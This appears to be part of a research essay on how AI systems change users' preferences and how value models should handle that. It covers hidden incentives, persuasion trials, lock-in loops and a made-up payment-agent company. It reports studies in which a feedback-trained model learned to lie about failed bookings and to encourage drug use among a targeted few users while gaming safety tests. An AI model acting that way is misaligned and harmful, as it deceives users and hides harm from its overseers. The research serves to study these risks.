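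It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether an influence is good. Staff might relax because the agent has proved reliable or because they have grown careless, and the scores could be the same either way. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that an influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation. The company could check its records of harm, since a rise in wrongful payments would suggest carelessness, but nobody has a comparable record for most political or personal values. The analysis also assumes that the AI's designer knows every reward function and how it changes, so the real problem is harder than the theoretical one.

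### How a learner can gain by changing its users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already studied how the training method affects whether an AI exploits such opportunities. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. This is the difference between learning and steering described earlier. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

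In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the error due to the other number's variance then. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should never cooperate.

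Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for later gains, although nobody had changed the score they were meant to maximise. Selection had favoured learners that made their own future easier. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the second test even without selection, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

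The researchers also simulated a news site where showing an article raised users' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of user. Because the researchers wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, it can't show how large the effect is on a real site.

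Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two tests, except in some settings with small populations, but it did not work on the simulated news site.

The payment example suggests one possible reason. Suppose the company tries many versions of its agent, each in its own branch for a year, and keeps those with the highest staff scores. Versions that pay without asking score 30, and versions that ask first score 24. If the versions instead move to a random branch every month, and half of them ask and half pay without asking, asking averages 0.5 a month and paying averages 0. But if three-quarters of the versions pay without asking, most branches are already relaxed when the next version arrives, so paying averages 1.5 and asking averages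 −0.25. Swapping can fail in this way once most versions influence people in the same direction.

Language models can learn this kind of behaviour from ordinary approval ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use to users who wanted to hear it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. An owner who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

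The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated and some of their reactions were unrealistic, so the experiments show what such training can teach a model but not how often this happens in real products.

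### How much assistants change people's opinions

A single conversation with an AI can change opinions considerably. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. An AI also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers. Trained experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster.

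AI advice also affects choices with a right answer. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale did not weaken its influence.

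*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers one explanation for such effects. In the studies, all participants talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

In these experiments, people talked with an AI that set out to persuade them. The best test of everyday use so far found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive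 conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations).

They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, even though every political campaign can use the technology. The absence of visible campaigns is weaker evidence than the eight-week trial, since nobody would notice a shift of one or two points without a comparison group. The trial covered only one economic policy, which may seldom come up in conversation. An assistant could have more effect on matters users discuss with it every day, such as work or relationships.

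People can also change what they do without changing what they believe. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI usually recommended spending less, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. How they explained inflation and how uncertain they were about it stayed largely the same. A value model that infers preferences from choices could mistake this change in behavior for a new preference for saving.

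### How use changes the ratings themselves

The most direct evidence for a value model's owner comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it behave more or less like a friend, and randomly assigned people to the versions. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people found the friendlier versions less engaging than they had at first and the colder ones more engaging.

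A reward model trained on first-session ratings would therefore have overstated the long-term advantage of friendliness almost threefold. It would have been more accurate if trained on helpfulness ratings, because the small difference in those ratings between the friendly and cold versions stayed the same all month.

Meanwhile, people became more attached to the AI. Their sadness when conversations ended increased under every version, and faster under the friendlier ones. They also came to feel less understood by the AI. The owner of a value model would have to decide whether the falling ratings or the growing attachment better represents what these people want.

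People sometimes rate AI more highly when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. People rated the version arguing for the conspiracy as more informative and trusted AI more after talking to it, so a reward model trained on their ratings could favour it. Correcting the misinformation afterwards reversed the effect on their beliefs. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

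Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who submit ratings may also have changed. The higher ratings could also mean that some people do want to hand over decisions.

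### Feedback between language models and their users

If developers train new models on what users say, the users' changed views enter the next model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this loop with a simple model. An AI learns from N − 1 users and gives each of their opinions a weight of λ₁. The users then learn from the AI and give its opinion a weight of λ₂. They treat it as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

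(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new observations can correct them, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The product plays much the same role as the feedback strength in the retraining examples. Real users won't necessarily end up this way, because they may give less weight to a source that combines many opinions, and fact-checking also counteracts the loop.

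In simulations with 100 artificial users, opinions on all four topics tested moved close to one extreme. Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year-long collection of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three version updates. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

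This evidence is suggestive at best. An update can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they value, and the researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers, similar to the one used to measure the influence of search rankings.

### Whose preferences to retrain on

When users' views change, the owner of a value model can retrain it on their present views or keep it trained on the old ones. Retraining may respect people's right to change their minds, but it may also endorse the AI's influence on them. Suppose the invented company surveys its staff in four ways about whether the agent should ask before making unusual payments.

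| Preferences | How the company measures them | Share who want the agent to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Survey at launch | 70% |
| Current | Survey of the agent's users after a year | 30% |
| Reflective | The same users after seeing the record of wrongful payments and the arguments on both sides | 55% |
| Influence-free | Survey after a year in randomly chosen branches without the agent | 60% |

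Outside drift lowered support for asking by 10 percentage points, and the deployment lowered it by another 30. If the company follows the majority, it would stop the agent from asking only if it used the current preferences.

The case for using people's initial preferences is that the AI can't have shaped them, and that people held them when they agreed to use it. But an AI that relies on them can't follow any later change of mind, including one unrelated to the AI. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

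Current preferences have the advantage of belonging to the people who now have to live with the AI. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules the adult who is giving it instructions. People also learn from experience, so staff who have used the agent for a year know things about it that they couldn't have known at launch.

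An AI could earn approval by changing what people want, and retraining would then treat their new preferences as freely chosen. Retraining more often doesn't solve this, because people whose preferences the AI has changed will confirm the new ones. For the same reason, a model that stays stable under retraining doesn't rule this out.

Reflective preferences, which people hold after considering good information, offer a way to separate persuasion from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation works by deceiving them. If a preference disappears once people learn the facts, as the conspiracy beliefs did after corrections, the owner has good reason not to train on it. In the company's survey, 25 of the 30 points the deployment removed come back once staff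 see the record. The remaining 5 may reflect what staff learned from using the agent.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, defend a version of this view. They argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI can't avoid influencing them, and that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Designers should instead limit the influence with several constraints. One requires

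D(τ; w_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened, w_T is the person's state of mind at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied the person then is with how things went. Taken alone, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because a thoroughly manipulated person may be perfectly satisfied. Much therefore depends on their other constraints, which are meant to limit manipulation and keep beliefs accurate. Their proposal is a sketch, and they leave open how to measure most of these quantities.

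Whoever chooses the information for a reflective survey can influence the answer. The company could get a different figure by showing staff the hours they saved first and the wrongful payments second. It should choose the material in advance, and preferably not let the agent write it.

Influence-free preferences are the easiest to defend as evidence, because they come from a holdout group, but they are harder to defend as a goal. People who have never used the agent may misjudge it, and an AI that followed only their views could never benefit from what its users had learned. Krueger and colleagues add that removing an AI's incentive to change people differs from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They prefer removing the incentive, because an AI should not prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

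No experiment can settle which preferences should count, but the choice matters less when the surveys agree. When they disagree, current preferences should count most for matters that affect only the user and are easy to reverse, such as the tone of an assistant's replies. Removing a safeguard is different because it may harm others, such as the company's suppliers, who aren't included in any of the four surveys. The company could reasonably keep the agent asking unless informed users and people at the branches without the agent both want it to stop. It has to set those branches aside before the full rollout.
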